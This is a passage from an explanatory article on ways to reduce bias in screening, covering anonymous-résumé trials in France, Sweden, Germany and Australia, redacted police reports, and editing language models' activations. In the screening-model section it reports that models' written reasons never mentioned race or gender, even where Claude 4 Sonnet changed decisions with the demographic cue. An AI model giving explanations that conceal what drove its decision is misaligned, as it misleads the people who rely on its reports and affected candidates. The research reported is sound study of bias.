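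The two kinds of bias can also work in opposite directions. Suppose a model adds 0.16 points for a woman's name and subtracts 0.10 for hobbies that suggest a woman. For a woman with those hobbies, hiding her name would turn a 0.06-point advantage into a 0.10-point disadvantage. The two studies used different models and scales, so they don't show that any one model does this, but an office could easily test its own model.

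*Beyond the Name* casts doubt on whether the remaining cues affect decisions much. Nine models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time, even though the résumés listed English as the only language. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the cues were faintest. Yet any common difference between the scores of minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

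The study also shows how a test can make models look biased. When the models had to choose one of two résumés, minority candidates appeared to be selected at 39% of the rate for Anglo candidates. Much of this gap arose because the models tended to choose whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

Neither fault explains the Singapore comparisons, because that team allowed ties and showed each pair in both orders. Its scoring test is easier to question, because only the highest number counts as a top score, even when a model barely separates two versions by giving them 86 and 85. The studies also used different cues and largely different models. Good evidence shows that background remains visible without a name, but whether it changes a decision depends on the screener.

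An office could delete the whole section of personal details, but it would have to do so for everyone. In the Singapore test with languages alone, GPT-5 mini preferred even the least favoured group's résumé over one with no languages listed about three times in four.

### The French trial of anonymous résumés

A French law of 2006 required firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the rules needed to enforce it. Instead, the state employment agency ran a trial in 2009 and 2010. According to *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2011), an agency adviser first selected suitable candidates for a job. A random draw then determined whether the employer received their résumés with or without personal details. For the anonymous résumés, the agency also arranged the interviews, so the employer didn't learn who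 the candidates were until they met.

The agency removed the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age and family details from CVs, according to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of social policies. About 1,000 firms took part, 62% of those invited, and the researchers followed 1,268 candidates. Candidates counted as minority if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

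| Chance of an interview | Résumé with personal details | Anonymous résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Minority candidates | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Other candidates | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |
| Women, when the recruiter was a man | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6 |
| Men, when the recruiter was a man | 1 in 5 | 1 in 13 |

Anonymity more than halved minority candidates' chances of an interview. Their disadvantage in getting interviews grew from 2.4 to 13 percentage points, according to J-PAL, and the gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points.

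The results for gender were very different. Anonymity stopped recruiters from favouring candidates of their own sex. With male recruiters, women's chances of getting the job rose from 1 in 167 to 1 in 17, even though the recruiters learned the candidates' gender at the interview. These figures must rest on very few hires, so their exact size is unreliable. Female recruiters had favoured women, but less strongly than men had favoured men. The two preferences largely cancelled out across the trial, so anonymity didn't improve women's chances on average.

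Removing the details didn't make recruitment harder, either. Firms filled as many jobs, took about as long and kept a similar share of recruits after the trial period, although the agency did the removal for them.

### How hiding an attribute can hurt the people it should protect

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous*, the journal article the researchers later published on the trial, gives two explanations for the minority result. One is that firms chose whether to participate, and those that volunteered were more willing than other firms to interview minority candidates. Anonymity prevented them from acting on that preference. The 2011 report had given this explanation less weight because the participants weren't all model employers.

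The other explanation is that the personal details changed how recruiters read the rest of the résumé. Gaps in employment were more common among minority candidates. A recruiter who knew that someone lived in a deprived neighbourhood could blame a gap on the local job market, but without the address the gap looked bad.

An invented example shows how this can create a difference between groups. Suppose half of minority candidates and a fifth of the others have a gap in employment. All the minority candidates live in deprived areas, and none of the others do. A recruiter takes 10 points off for a gap but only 4 if the candidate lives in a deprived area, so the average penalty is 2 points in both groups (half of 4 and a fifth of 10). If the recruiter can't see the address and takes off 10 points for every gap, the average rises to 5 points for minority candidates and stays at 2 for the others.

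The French agency only deleted details. Keeping the context in general terms, such as "out of work for a year in an area of high unemployment", might have prevented some of this damage.

France abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of the trial. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* cautions that a compulsory scheme might have different effects, because it would include the firms that refused to take part.

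### Trials in Sweden, Germany and Australia

A Swedish trial had better results. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2012), in *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?*, studied hiring by the city of Gothenburg, where some districts used anonymous applications. Women and applicants of non-Western origin both became more likely to get an interview. Women also received more job offers, but applicants of non-Western origin did not, possibly because discrimination against them moved to the interview. The city didn't assign the procedure at random, so other differences between the districts may have affected the results.

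In Germany, the federal anti-discrimination agency ran a pilot with eight employers from 2010, covering more than 8,000 applications. The pilot had no randomly chosen comparison group. Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, who evaluated it, concluded in *Anonymous Job Applications in Europe* (2012) that the effect depends on how an employer hired before. Anonymity can reduce discrimination where it exists, but it can also block measures that favour a disadvantaged group.

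The same three researchers ran a randomised trial in a setting closer to graduate admissions, where new PhD economists were applying for research posts. When applications carried names, women were more likely than men to be invited to interview, and anonymising them removed that advantage.

The Australian government found a similar pattern among its own staff. For *Going blind to see more clearly* (2017), Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues asked more than 2,100 public servants to shortlist candidates for an imaginary senior job. Compared with participants who saw anonymous applications, those who saw names were 2.9% more likely to shortlist women and 3.2% less likely to shortlist men. They were also 8.6% more likely to shortlist women from ethnic minorities. The participants may have been fairer to women in this exercise than they would be at work.

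An admissions office should therefore use paired male and female versions to find out which way its readers lean before it hides anything.

### Police reports without race

Some American prosecutors already use software to remove indications of race from the free text of police reports. Prosecutors decide whether to charge a suspect largely by reading these reports, which may reveal race through names, physical descriptions and neighbourhoods. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that replaces such details with neutral labels and keeps the account of what happened. A large district attorney's office used it on incoming felony cases.

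The redaction made it difficult for a human reader to guess the suspect's race, but charging rates hardly changed. The researchers had expected this because they had found little evidence that the office treated suspects differently by race beforehand. The program can't correct decisions the police have already made, such as whom to stop and what to put in the report.

A 2022 California law made this kind of review compulsory from 1 January 2025. Prosecutors must first assess a case from a redacted report and then review the full file. If the second review changes the outcome, they must record why. Offices may exclude some kinds of cases.

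Admissions offices could copy the two stages. A committee would rate the rewritten letters first and then read the originals. It could then adjust its ratings for a recent migration or an interrupted education, but it would have to record its reasons for any change. This would reduce the loss of context that probably hurt minority candidates in France. It would also allow some bias, though the recorded reasons would make that easier to detect.

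### Highlighting words for the reader

Another approach leaves the letter's wording unchanged and highlights certain words for the reader. Da, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Visual Salience to Mitigate Gender Bias in Recommendation Letters* with 560 people who had at least a bachelor's degree. Each person read two letters that ChatGPT had written for college applicants and rated how competitive each applicant was from 1 to 7. The first letter was always plain, and the second was either plain or had some words highlighted.

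Letters with more words associated with men, such as "confident" and "talented", scored 0.33 points higher than letters with more words associated with women, such as "warm" and "hardworking". There were only four letters, so part of the difference may come from their other content.

| Highlighted words | Change in rating | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with women | −0.24 | 0.001 |
| Associated with women and with men | 0.00 | 0.97 |
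| Suggesting a competitive applicant | +0.13 | 0.07 |

Highlighting the words associated with women made matters worse. Readers who saw both kinds of words highlighted also received an explanation of gendered language, but it had no measurable effect. The gain from highlighting competitive words could be due to chance. Most participants (63%) said the highlighting hadn't influenced them.

An earlier pilot used real letters for doctoral applicants, with names removed and pronouns replaced by "they". Readers guessed the applicant's gender correctly 47% of the time in one round and 54% in another, no better than chance. This suggests that a word like "warm" can lower a rating even if the reader can't tell that the applicant is a woman, so replacing such words could change decisions even when the letter already hides the applicant's gender well.

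### Changing the screening model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks edited screening models' activations (the numbers a model calculates as it reads) after finding that instructions against bias were unreliable. The instructions worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added a real company's description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic cue changed. Asking for explanations did not help in the Singapore study either, where the average gap between groups rose slightly.

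Karvonen and Marks first ran short texts about people of different groups through a model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction, *u*, that represents race or gender. They then set each activation's projection on that direction, *v·u*, to a neutral value, *b*, halfway between the two groups' averages:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*) *u*

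Suppose the average projection is 3 for texts about men and 1 for texts about women, so *b* is 2. The software moves an activation with a projection of 3 down by 1 and one with a projection of 1 up by 1, so both end at 2. It does this for every token in every layer of the network. Setting the projection to zero, as in the older method for debiasing word vectors, badly damaged some models.

The change reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

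In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with smaller models. They used Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, to admit or reject imaginary university applicants whose names suggested their race. It admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black ones. Telling it not to discriminate made its decisions more unequal and lowered its admission rate by 25 percentage points.

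They then trained a program to find the part of Gemma's activations that represented race, and replaced that part with its average over many applicants. This reduced their measure of bias by 57%, though it slightly reversed the original preference, with the model admitting 63% of Black applicants and 57.5% of white ones. When the researchers presented the applicants' details as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the correction cut admissions from 41% to 4%. An office that edits a model would therefore need to test it again after every change to its instructions or forms. Scoring listed criteria avoids this particular problem because it doesn't alter the model.

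Pushing the activations towards the other gender is less safe than using a neutral value. Simai and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on Llama 2. Before any change, a newly trained classifier could recover a person's original gender from the activations 78% of the time. This rose to 99% after a method that adds a fixed amount in the direction of the other gender, probably because the direction of the push depended on the original gender. Their own method lowered the figure to 63%, but it also reduced accuracy in identifying the person's profession by 6.7 percentage points.
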